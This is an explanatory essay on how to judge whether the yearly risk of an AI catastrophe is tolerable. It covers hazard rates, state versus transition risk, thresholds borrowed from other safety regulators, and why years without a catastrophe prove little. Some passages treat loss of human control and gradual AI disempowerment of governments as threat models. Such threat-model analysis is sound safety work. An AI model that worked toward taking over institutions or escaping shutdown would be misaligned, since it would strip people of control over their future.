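# How to tell whether the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe has become tolerable

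## The yearly rate of catastrophe and what it means for it to be low

An AI catastrophe is a global disaster that advanced artificial intelligence causes or makes possible. Unless a source defines it otherwise, "catastrophe" below means that at least one in ten living people die within five years. No AI catastrophe has happened so far. In many accounts of a good outcome from AI, the yearly chance of catastrophe eventually becomes low and stays low. Someone will eventually have to judge whether the world has reached that state. A government might lift emergency controls on AI developers, or end a pause on new systems, based on that judgement.

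Suppose a decade has passed without an AI disaster, capable AI systems run in hospitals, ministries and power grids, and an adviser tells the government that the danger is over. The ten quiet years are in the past, but the adviser is making a claim about next year and the years after it. Making that claim precise enough to be right or wrong requires a hazard rate, the quantity actuaries use for deaths and engineers use for machine failures.

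### Hazard, survival and the units of risk

Write h(t) for the hazard rate at time t, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet. Write S(t) for the probability of reaching time t without one. Over a short interval dt, survival loses a share h(t)dt of whatever was left, so dS/dt = −h(t)S(t). Starting from S(0) = 1, this gives

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$$

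In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this formula to study whether faster technological progress endangers civilisation. They call the integral, the area under the hazard curve, cumulative risk. It is not a probability and can exceed one. If the cumulative risk is H, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) considers a hazard of 0.01 a month for loss of human control over AI. This adds up to 0.12 over a year, which is a probability of about 11%. Conversely, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of ln 4, or about 1.39.

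For a rate that stays constant, the conversions come out like this:

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of catastrophe in 10 years | Chance in 100 years | Chance of 1,000 years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 63% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 99% |

The choice of unit affects how alarming a number sounds. A risk of 20% per century is only about 0.22% a year. Conversely, a small monthly risk can add up to a large total. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the example of capping existential risk at 1% per month for each AI company. If three companies ran at the cap for eighteen months, their monthly risks would add up to 0.54, which corresponds to a 42% chance of catastrophe. The group's example reflects this, pairing the monthly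 cap with a total risk of around 40%, down from 75% with no cap.

### Low, and staying low

If the yearly rate of catastrophe stays at 0.1%, which sounds tolerable to many people, the chance of getting through 1,000 years without one is e^(−1), about 37%. If the rate instead starts at 0.1% and halves at the end of every century, the first century adds 0.1 to cumulative risk, the second 0.05, the third 0.025, and the infinite series sums to 0.2. The chance of never suffering the catastrophe is then e^(−0.2), about 82%. Measuring the rate during the first century would not distinguish between these two cases.

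In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines "existential security" as a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. According to *Existential security*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, reaching this state is the first step in Ord's strategy for humanity and requires both reducing the most pressing risks and nearly eliminating later ones. Ord does not ask for zero risk, which he thinks nobody could achieve.

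Michael Aird argues in a commentary on the book that, to meet the definition, the yearly rate must either trend downwards indefinitely, with occasional rises along the way, or stay extremely low and roughly stable. In his example of the stable case, a rate of one in 100 trillion per year for a trillion years gives a total risk of about 1%.

Even if the yearly rate keeps falling, it may fall too slowly for long-run survival. Suppose the rate again starts at 0.1% a year and gradually falls to half that after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three, and so on. The chance of survival is about 79% at 1,000 years and 40% at a million, and it keeps falling towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the general rule that long-run survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite. A world that freezes its technology, and with it a small but constant hazard, also fails this test,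 though it may last far longer than a reckless one.

Few governments plan thousands of years ahead, so a cabinet might reasonably call a steady risk of 0.01% a year low, since it adds up to about 0.5% over fifty years. What figure it should accept depends on costs and benefits as well as on the risk. The adviser could therefore be right that the danger is over for the next two generations, even if it is not over in Ord's sense. One benchmark for the longer view is the existential risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts this risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. A man-made existential risk of 0.1% a year would be at least 870 times as large.

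### The acute risk period and the time of perils

The "acute risk period" can be defined as the time during which the hazard rate is far above the level hoped for afterwards. Contributors to the online forum LessWrong instead use the term for the span of history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation. They picture it ending when humanity has matured and spread so far across the stars that no single act could destroy everyone. The definition based on the rate is more useful for making decisions, because the LessWrong definition would keep the period open for centuries even if nobody came near to using that destructive power.

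Ord dates the start of the present danger to the atomic bomb. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he described the precipice as a narrow ledge that humanity must walk along, "a uniquely dangerous span" with safer ground beyond it. The astronomer Carl Sagan had earlier written of planetary civilisations that discover science, gain the means to destroy themselves, and either survive a "time of perils" or perish in it.

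The hypothesis that humanity is in a time of perils combines several claims, which *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) separates in a small model. Humanity faces a risk r per century for N centuries. If it survives, the risk drops to a much lower level r′ and stays there. The chance of surviving the perilous period is (1 − r)^N. With r at 20%, that is 64% if the period lasts two centuries and 11% if it lasts ten. If humanity survives, its expected future is about 99 more centuries when r′ is 1% and about 999 when r′ is 0.1%. Someone can therefore accept that risk is high now and still reject the hypothesis because they think the period will last too long or the drop afterwards will be too small. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false.

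Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason why the hazard rate might fall. As a society grows richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to it and its future is worth more, so it will give up more consumption for safety. Under the right conditions, the hazard rate rises with technology, peaks, and then falls fast enough for cumulative risk to stay finite. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. The argument is about what a sensible planner would do. They acknowledge that the simpler version of their model, which has no planner, gives no reason to think the world is on a path to safety.

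Some models assume from the start that the danger will end. For example, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) follows an AI developer through a takeoff period, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and assumes that the danger ends when the period does. This is a fair assumption for studying how to get through a takeoff, but it means the model can't be evidence for the adviser's claim that the world is safe afterwards.

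### Risk from a condition and risk from a change

The hazard rate measures risk per unit of time, which suits dangers that build up the longer people are exposed to them. For example, the longer humanity goes without a defence against asteroids, the more likely one is to hit. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* calls this a state risk, which accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. It contrasts this with a step or transition risk, which comes from moving from one condition to another, however long the move takes. The distinction seems to go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Building a much more capable AI is perhaps the clearest candidate for a transition risk, because the danger lies in switching on something whose properties nobody yet knows.

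The yearly risk of catastrophe can fall because the danger has been postponed, even if the total risk stays the same. Suppose that each new generation of AI systems carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and that companies release three generations a year. The chance of catastrophe in a year is then 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. If a government orders a one-year pause, the rate for that year drops to nearly zero. But if ten more generations remain before development ends, each still carrying a 2% risk, the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe is about 18% with or without the pause.

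Slowing down has the same effect, but milder. At one generation a year instead of three, the yearly rate falls from 6% to 2%, but the total risk across the ten generations is still 18%.

The rate during a pause is near zero but not zero, because systems already in use can still cause a catastrophe. Gan's models therefore include two kinds of hazard. State hazard accumulates every month that a model of a given capability is in the world, and step hazard accumulates with every unit of capability gained, regardless of speed. Slowing down adds months of state hazard without changing step hazard. If systems in use carried a risk of 0.3% a year, stretching ten generations from three and a third years to ten years would add about two percentage points of cumulative risk.

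On these assumptions, a pause lowers total risk only if people use the time to make the later steps safer. If a year of safety research cut the risk per generation from 2% to 1%, the total risk over the ten remaining generations would fall from 18% to a little under 10%, a reduction far larger than the risk added by another year's exposure. Gan emphasises this effect most. In a scenario he calibrated to the AI Futures Project's judgements, a developer that learns first and then resumes the full-speed path, with spare computing power still going to safety, faces an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed throughout. That result holds only if safety research is productive enough, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of research reduces the hazard.

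Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, mostly because their assumptions differ. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology (all risk is state risk) and some later level is safe, then speeding up lowers cumulative risk because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level. The yearly rate may still rise for a while. In conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write a transition hazard as the speed of technological change, raised to a power ζ, times a factor for how dangerous the technology is. This hazard is zero when technology stands still. When ζ is 1, speed makes no direct difference to the total, as in the example of the ten generations. When ζ is above 1, running experiments side by side is more dangerous than running the same experiments in sequence, so speed directly increases the risk. They note that their case for speed applies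 only when everything that bears on the risk, including defences, accelerates equally. If AI capabilities accelerate and safeguards do not, cumulative risk can go from finite to infinite.

A yearly number could be low because the world has become safe, or because the next dangerous step is still some way off. To support the adviser's claim, an estimate has to cover the yearly risk from systems already in use and, separately, the risk from each major step still to come, and roughly how many steps remain.

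### What it could mean to measure the rate

Nobody can read h(t) off an instrument, and the word "measure" has two quite different meanings here.

The rate can mean a physical frequency, which is how often catastrophes would occur across many worlds like this one. Engineers estimate such frequencies for valves and turbines by watching thousands of them. Ord told Fitch that estimating a chance of about 1% precisely might take at least a thousand trials, with at least ten occurrences of the outcome. For existential catastrophe, we have only one world to observe, and the first catastrophe would end the observations. It is also doubtful that a well-defined frequency exists, because each generation of AI differs from the last and there is no agreement on which worlds count as "like this one".

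Under the other meaning, the rate is a justified degree of belief, the probability that a careful person should assign given all the available evidence. Ord calls these "evidential probabilities". Most published numbers about AI catastrophe are of this type, and the people who publish them usually say so. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives what he calls subjective probabilities for claims he describes as imprecisely operationalised. The AI Futures Project would have a regulator enforce its monthly cap using a weighted average of third-party assessors' estimates, which it concedes are subjective. A developer could therefore comply with the cap even if the assessors were badly wrong about the danger.

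From here on, "estimate of the hazard rate" is meant in this second sense. Some estimates are still better than others, because evidence can support or undermine a degree of belief, and a forecaster's record on other questions can give some reason to trust or distrust it.

The choice affects the arithmetic because a degree of belief usually spreads over several possible physical rates. Suppose an assessor thinks the true hazard is equally likely to be 2% or 0.02% a year. The average today is 1.01%. After fifty years without a catastrophe, the higher rate is less probable and the average falls to about 0.56%, even though the true hazard is constant under either hypothesis. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes the same effect in AI agents' failure rates. Analysts had concluded that agents become less likely to fail the longer they have been working on a task. The paper argues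 that the data pool many different tasks, and that a mixture of different constant failure rates is enough to make the overall rate appear to fall.

The correct way to estimate the chance of lasting 1,000 years is to calculate it under each hypothesis and then average the results. This gives 41%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the world was fairly safe from the start. Holding the average rate constant at 1.01% a year would wrongly give a chance of about 1 in 24,000.

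If the adviser reports that the yearly rate has halved, the government therefore needs to know why. New safeguards may have made catastrophe less likely, in which case removing them would bring the danger back. Or the assessors may have learned that the danger was always smaller than they feared, and some of the safeguards may never have been needed.

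## Choosing the event, the scope and the tolerable rate

Before the adviser can call the yearly risk tolerable, somebody has to choose the event, decide whose AI systems count, and set the tolerable rate. Evidence alone cannot settle these choices, and each can change the answer by a large factor.

### The event

An event meets the threshold of one in ten living people if it kills about 800 million within five years. An engineered pandemic that killed 400 million would not count, and neither would a bloodless takeover by AI systems that then held power permanently. The threshold is useful because people could check the death toll afterwards.

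It is harder to decide which harms to blame on an AI model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, start from the "but-for" test that lawyers use, under which a harm counts if it would not have happened without the model. They think this test alone would include a huge number of cases where the model contributed only a little. A rule might therefore cover only direct harms. A terrorist attack planned with a model's help would count, but harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI would not.

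Extinction is a stricter test than the death threshold in most respects, since it excludes a disaster that kills 99% of people if the survivors recover. But it includes some outcomes that the death threshold misses, such as a population that dwindles to nothing over two centuries without ever losing a tenth of its members in five years. How much worse extinction is than near-extinction depends on one's values. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) asks whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone. People who answer yes place a high value on future lives, since the immediate death tolls are nearly equal. Kent doubts that the public has debated the question enough for anyone to know what people in general think.

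The estimated risk also depends on how long the harm is allowed to take. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began operating at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, one group of physicists calculated an upper bound on the chance that ten years of experiments would destroy the Earth. Kent reports that their bound was 2 in 100 million for a quick destruction, but a hundred times higher, 2 in a million, for one that might take up to a billion years. For AI, Koessler and colleagues consider counting only harm that occurs within twelve months, which would suit the business cycle, but they point out that a group might need several years to develop a biological weapon.

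Permanent disempowerment, in which people live on but no longer control their future, fits the hazard rate worst, because the survival formula in the previous section requires a moment at which survival ends. Suppose that governments hand their budgets to AI systems in one decade, their courts in the next and their armies in the one after, until no group of people could take the decisions back. Each step might be popular and look reversible. The catastrophe would have no obvious date and would not appear in a count of deaths. A rule that covers only direct harms would also exclude it, because most of the damage comes from how institutions change in response to AI.

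An assessor could date the event to the point of no return. Nobody could recognise that point at the time, because whether a loss is permanent depends on every later century, but the assessor can still estimate the probability that humanity has already passed it. If that probability rises from 2% to 2.5% over a year, the implied hazard for the year is 0.5/98, or about 0.5%, provided that the rise reflects a change in the world and not just new information about it. A government could also choose an event it can test for, such as losing the ability to shut down a class of AI systems within a month while keeping hospitals and water supplies running. This would detect some gradual losses of control, though a country might pass the test and still have handed over most important decisions to AI.

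An adviser who has looked only at the risk of mass death should say so, because a claim that "the danger is over" would otherwise also cover disempowerment, about which the adviser has no evidence.

### One model, one company or all AI

Suppose that twenty developers each keep their own chance of causing a catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.9999²⁰, or about 1 in 500. Over fifty years, that chance rises to 9.5%. If the developers all rely on the same safety technique and would all fail together, the total yearly risk could be as low as 1 in 10,000. To hold the whole world to 1 in 10,000 without assuming that they would fail together, a regulator would have to limit each developer to about 1 in 200,000, and lower that limit whenever a new developer entered the market. Applying the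 1 in 10,000 limit to each model would be looser still. If each of the twenty developers ran five models, the total would be about 1 in 100 a year.

Civil aviation has a precedent for dividing a total tolerable rate among individual failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the history in its guidance for aircraft manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). In the 1960s, the British regulators who certified Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of these accidents to the design of aircraft systems, so they allowed one catastrophic system failure of any kind per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic "failure conditions" and gave each an equal share of that rate.

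The result is aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour, which applies to each failure condition separately. An aircraft with a hundred such conditions, all at the limit, would face a total risk of about 1 in 1,100 over a year of non-stop flying.

A limit has to be stricter the smaller the part of the danger it covers. Koessler and colleagues illustrate this with American rocket launches. Regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. The British regulators could divide their total because they assumed a maximum number of failure conditions. Koessler and colleagues describe the models of how AI might cause harm as underdeveloped, so it is hard to see what would justify a similar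 assumption for AI.

Some of the risk also can't be attributed to any single developer. Competition may shorten everyone's safety testing, systems from different companies may interact in ways that no company tested, and societies may hand over control to many AI products at once. Adding up the developers' own risk estimates would leave out most of this shared risk.

Measuring only the risk that each model adds can also miss part of the total. Suppose five companies offer models that are equally good at helping terrorists make a pathogen, and a terrorist needs only one. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, but the five together may have raised the yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

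Koessler and colleagues generally favour a limit on added risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but they recognise this problem. They write that it is unclear whether the baseline should include AI systems that are already available and, if so, whose. If companies can include in the baseline the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so.

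The right scope for the adviser's claim is all AI in the world. Limits on individual models or companies can help reduce the total risk, but we can't conclude that the total is low just because certain companies have each met their limit.

### How other industries choose the number

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands. It treats risks in the top band as unacceptable whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons. It would not usually ask for further action on risks in the bottom, "broadly acceptable" band. People put up with risks in the middle, "tolerable" band for the sake of a benefit, but they expect someone to assess them properly, review them from time to time and keep them "as low as reasonably practicable". Koessler and colleagues explain that this usually means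 a company must keep adding safeguards until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

HSE puts the upper limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers. For people outside the industry, who bear the risk because society as a whole benefits, the limit is 1 in 10,000. For both groups, it treats a risk below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. The risks in most industries are well below the upper limits. For example, the yearly risk of death in construction was about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000, and the public's yearly risk from domestic gas in the late 1990s was about 1 in 1.5 million.

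These limits apply to the risk to one person, so they have to be converted into a yearly probability of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would kill 10% of people and has a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, each person's risk of dying in it is 1 in 10,000 a year, the point at which HSE would call an imposed risk unacceptable. To reach the broadly acceptable band, the yearly probability of catastrophe would have to fall to 1 in 100,000.

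The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its safety goals on the risks that people already run. Under these goals, as described in lecture slides by the nuclear engineer Andrew Kadak (2008), a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' background risk of death by accident or cancer. This comes to 1 in 2 million a year for early death and 1 in 500,000 a year for fatal cancer. The NRC describes these figures as goals and not limits, so a plant that misses one has not automatically broken a rule.

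An advisory committee also wanted a fundamental goal for damage to the reactor core. Such damage may harm nobody, but it is a step towards a serious release of radiation. According to an NRC (2000) voting record, the committee had a figure of 1 in 10,000 in mind. The commissioners declined to make preventing core damage a safety goal in its own right.

These limits on individual risk don't distinguish between a thousand separate deaths and a thousand deaths at once. HSE also has a limit for accidents that kill many people, under which the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure goes back to the petrochemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements.

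A 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an event that kills fifty people is an expected loss of 0.01 lives a year. If the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, a catastrophe that kills 800 million people is permitted at most once in 80 billion years. The table compares this limit with the limits for individuals, assuming a world population of 8 billion.

| Starting point | Yearly limit if a tenth of people die | Yearly limit if everyone dies |
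|---|---|---|
| HSE, upper limit for a member of the public | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE, edge of the broadly acceptable band | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| NRC goal for early death, from Kadak | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| HSE, limit for 50 deaths, scaled in proportion | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 800 billion |

So limits for the same catastrophe, all drawn from one British document, differ by a factor of 80 million. The lowest is probably too strict, because it treats all the AI in the world as one chemical plant. If AI brings as much benefit as 100,000 such plants, a regulator might allow it 100,000 times the risk, or about 1 in 800,000 a year. HSE also warns that its limit for multiple deaths applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be suitable even for a burst dam. According to its guidance on nuclear power, HSE does not apply exactly the same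 limits to every industry, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

Even without such extreme scaling, regulators disagree widely about how often a large accident is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

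Aviation regulators have requirements beyond the numerical limit. Under the FAA guidance, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A calculated probability of one in a billion is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The calculation leaves out mistakes by pilots and mechanics, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on them. Many routes to an AI catastrophe depend on what people choose to do with a system, so a limit borrowed from aviation would have to cover human behavior, which the aviation calculation leaves out.

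### Limits proposed for AI

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, or in other ways. Koessler and colleagues call the first type a capability threshold, such as a model's ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A risk threshold states the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm, for instance that a model may raise the chance of a successful biological attack by no more than 0.01 percentage points. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published capability thresholds, but companies did not appear to have clear limits on risk.

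A capability is easier to test than a risk, but the danger from it depends on circumstances. The same model is more dangerous when more terrorists want to use it and less dangerous when hospitals and laboratories are better prepared. Two capability thresholds, say for hacking and for biology, may also permit very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. Risk thresholds avoid both problems, and setting one in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

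The main objection to a strict limit is that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, which is easy to defend when the risk is so uncertain. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could require outside assessors, or have different people estimate each step of an attack so that no one person controls the final number.

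They recommend combining the two types. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then uses a model of how harm might arise to work out which capabilities would exceed that level, and relies mainly on tests of those capabilities. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. This approach seems sensible for a company deciding whether to release a model. It helps the adviser less, because the adviser can't infer the yearly risk from a passed capability test until someone has estimated the link between the two.

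Koessler and colleagues do not propose a tolerable rate, and they regard regulators as the most legitimate people to choose one. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries. But AI may bring benefits that no other industry can match, so Koessler and colleagues think a proper comparison of costs and benefits may be necessary. Maritime regulators have tried something like this. They used airline revenues to estimate how much benefit society requires for each death it tolerates, then applied the same ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor guide for AI, because it may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

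The AI Futures Project gave an illustrative cap on risk of 1% a month, or about 11% a year, for each company. If the catastrophe were extinction, one company at the cap would expose every person to a yearly risk of death more than a thousand times HSE's upper limit for the public. The comparison is a little unfair, since the group expected far more risk without a cap, but the cap is still far above what any safety regulator would call tolerable.

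### Whether ordinary limits carry over to extinction

Physicists have faced the question of an acceptable extinction risk before. In the 1940s, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton later reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have called off the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Kent found no calculation that could have produced this figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too high as an estimate of the risk. Still, the figure suggests how much risk one senior scientist thought was acceptable to get the bomb during a world war.

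The worry about RHIC was that a collision might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter it touched into strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also argued from observation. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and stars do not seem to be turning into strange matter. One of the groups, Dar and colleagues, derived the bound of 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life and described it as safe and stringent.

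Kent multiplied that probability by the world's population, then 6 billion, and got up to 120 expected deaths. He doubted that the experiment would have received political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. If society is averse to risk, as is usually assumed, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the same expected number of lives. The weakest bound from the other group, Busza and colleagues, allowed 60,000 expected deaths. The head of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd".

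Dar and colleagues had also claimed that their bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as the bound allowed, the yearly risks would add up to 1 over that time, which means a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

These were upper bounds, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well have been zero. He objected to what people had been willing to call safe. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), which revisits the episode, also cautions that the flaws in the safety analyses do not imply that the collider was dangerous.

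To find a better limit, he started from British policy on radioactive waste, which limits the risk of killing about five people to 1 in a million a year. The world's population was about a billion times larger than five, so a consistent policy would require the yearly risk of extinction to be well below 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion. That figure counts only people alive today. If humanity might otherwise last another billion years at roughly its present size, the loss would be about 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit would drop to 10⁻²².

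The "asteroid test" holds that a man-made extinction risk is acceptable if it is below the natural risk from large asteroids, which Kent puts at about one in a billion a year. The reasoning is that extinction risks already exist, so a smaller new one hardly matters. Kent objects that an unavoidable risk does not justify adding an avoidable one. The fact that everyone dies eventually would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year. People may also be able to deflect asteroids, so even the natural risk may be avoidable.

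A more serious reply is that people also die because of caution. Kent accepts part of this. His limits leave out the benefits of taking the risk, which for RHIC included a small chance of a discovery that would save many people. For AI the potential benefits are much larger. Suppose AI would lead to medicines that prevent a million deaths a year, and a year's delay means those people die. They make up 1 in 8,000 of the world's population. If only people alive today count, and society is neutral about risk, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. If Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives count as well, the break-even point falls to 1 in 100 billion.

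This argument undermines limits like 10⁻¹⁵ for any technology with large benefits, but it does not justify high rates. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, or 0.75% of the population. Even an AI that prevented all these deaths would be expected to kill more people alive today than it saved if its yearly extinction risk were above 0.75%. Counting years of life instead of lives would lower that threshold, since many of those 60 million are old.

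The argument also assumes that benefits to some people can make up for risks imposed on others. HSE does not fully accept this. Its upper limit on risk applies whatever the benefits, and it believes society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk at any probability. A cabinet that agrees will first set a ceiling on risk, then weigh costs and benefits only for risks below it.

The strictest limits are also impractical, because nobody could show that an activity meets them. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent warned that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the aim is to rule out global catastrophe. Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at 10⁻¹⁵, but has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100 million, and lowering the original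 figure would barely change it. AI developers have no well-tested theory that rules out disaster, so a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ would in effect ban AI.

A government should choose its limit before it sees the risk estimate. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the outcome to help agree acceptable bounds well before any risky experiment. Nobody had done this at Brookhaven. Busza and colleagues at first said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew this description after Kent objected, but by his account the US government had already approved the experiments, partly because of the original paper.

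## What years without a catastrophe can show

Suppose the government has decided to tolerate an AI catastrophe rate of 0.1% a year. The adviser's simplest evidence that the world meets this limit is that ten years have passed without a catastrophe. Those years support the adviser's case, but they rule out only very high rates.

### The rule of three

Assume for now that the hazard rate has been constant, at λ a year. The chance of T years without a catastrophe is then e^(−λT). The higher the rate, the luckier a quiet record would have to be, and at some rate the record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

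$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

If T years pass without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on a constant yearly rate is about 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ten such years give a bound of about 30% a year. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and lowering it to 1 in 100,000, the edge of HSE's broadly acceptable band for an event that kills a tenth of people, would take 300,000.

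The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) discusses a RAND Corporation study that compared such cars with American drivers, whose fatality rate in 2013 was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. At the time of the paper, the developer Waymo had driven a little over 20 million. Waymo could collect miles faster by adding cars, but evidence from years without an AI catastrophe accumulates only one year at a time.

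The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this quiet would occur at most 5% of the time. This is easy to mistake for a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, which nobody can calculate without also specifying how plausible each rate was before seeing the record.

A decade without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the yearly risk is low rather than moderate. The chance of such a decade is 90% if the risk is 1% a year and 99% if it is 0.1%, so the adviser would probably have seen no catastrophe even if the risk were ten times too high.

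### The odds of lasting as long again

The Bayesian version of the calculation answers the adviser's question more directly, because it gives a probability of getting through the next t years. It needs a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates before anyone looks at the record. The simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible. After T quiet years, the distribution over rates becomes Te^(−λT), and averaging the chance of survival over it gives

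$$P(\text{survive } t \text{ more years}) = \int_0^\infty T e^{-\lambda T}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

This derivation comes from *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), which examines how far a long test without failures can justify trust in a computer program. When t equals T, the result is one half, so a run of years without a catastrophe supports only even odds that the next equally long run will also be free of one.

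| Quiet years so far | 95% upper bound on the yearly rate | Chance of another 10 quiet years | Chance of another 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 50% | 9% |
| 100 | 3% | 91% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99% | 91% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 97% |

After ten years without a catastrophe, the flat prior gives a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of one in the eleventh. Few people would believe this figure, and the main problem is the prior, under which a rate between one and two catastrophes a year is initially as plausible as a rate between zero and one. Littlewood and Strigini chose it to represent complete ignorance, but concede that it is rather unrealistic.

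A more realistic prior gives more believable answers, but then the answers come mostly from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini use a family of priors with two adjustable numbers, a and b, for which the chance of surviving t more years is

$$\left(\frac{b+T}{b+T+t}\right)^a$$

When a is 1, b works like a number of catastrophe-free years that the assessor imagines having already seen. Suppose one assessor starts with an average rate of 0.1% a year (b = 1,000) and another with 5% (b = 20). Before looking at the record, the first puts humanity's chance of getting through the next century without a catastrophe at 90.9%, and the second puts it at 17%. After ten years without a catastrophe, their estimates for the following century rise to 91.0% and 23%, but they still disagree for the same reasons as before.

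Littlewood and Strigini consider software that should have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. The developers test it for a thousand hours and see no failures. In one example, an assessor can then conclude that the software meets the requirement only if, before the test, they already gave it a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours. The test raises that chance by about four percentage points, to 50%. With a different prior distribution, the starting belief has to be 49.9%.

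### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

These examples belong to a broader argument about "ultra-high" reliability, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers may sometimes build software this reliable but could not know it until the software had been in use for a very long time.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long the test would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one machine, or 114 years with 10,000 machines, and that one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

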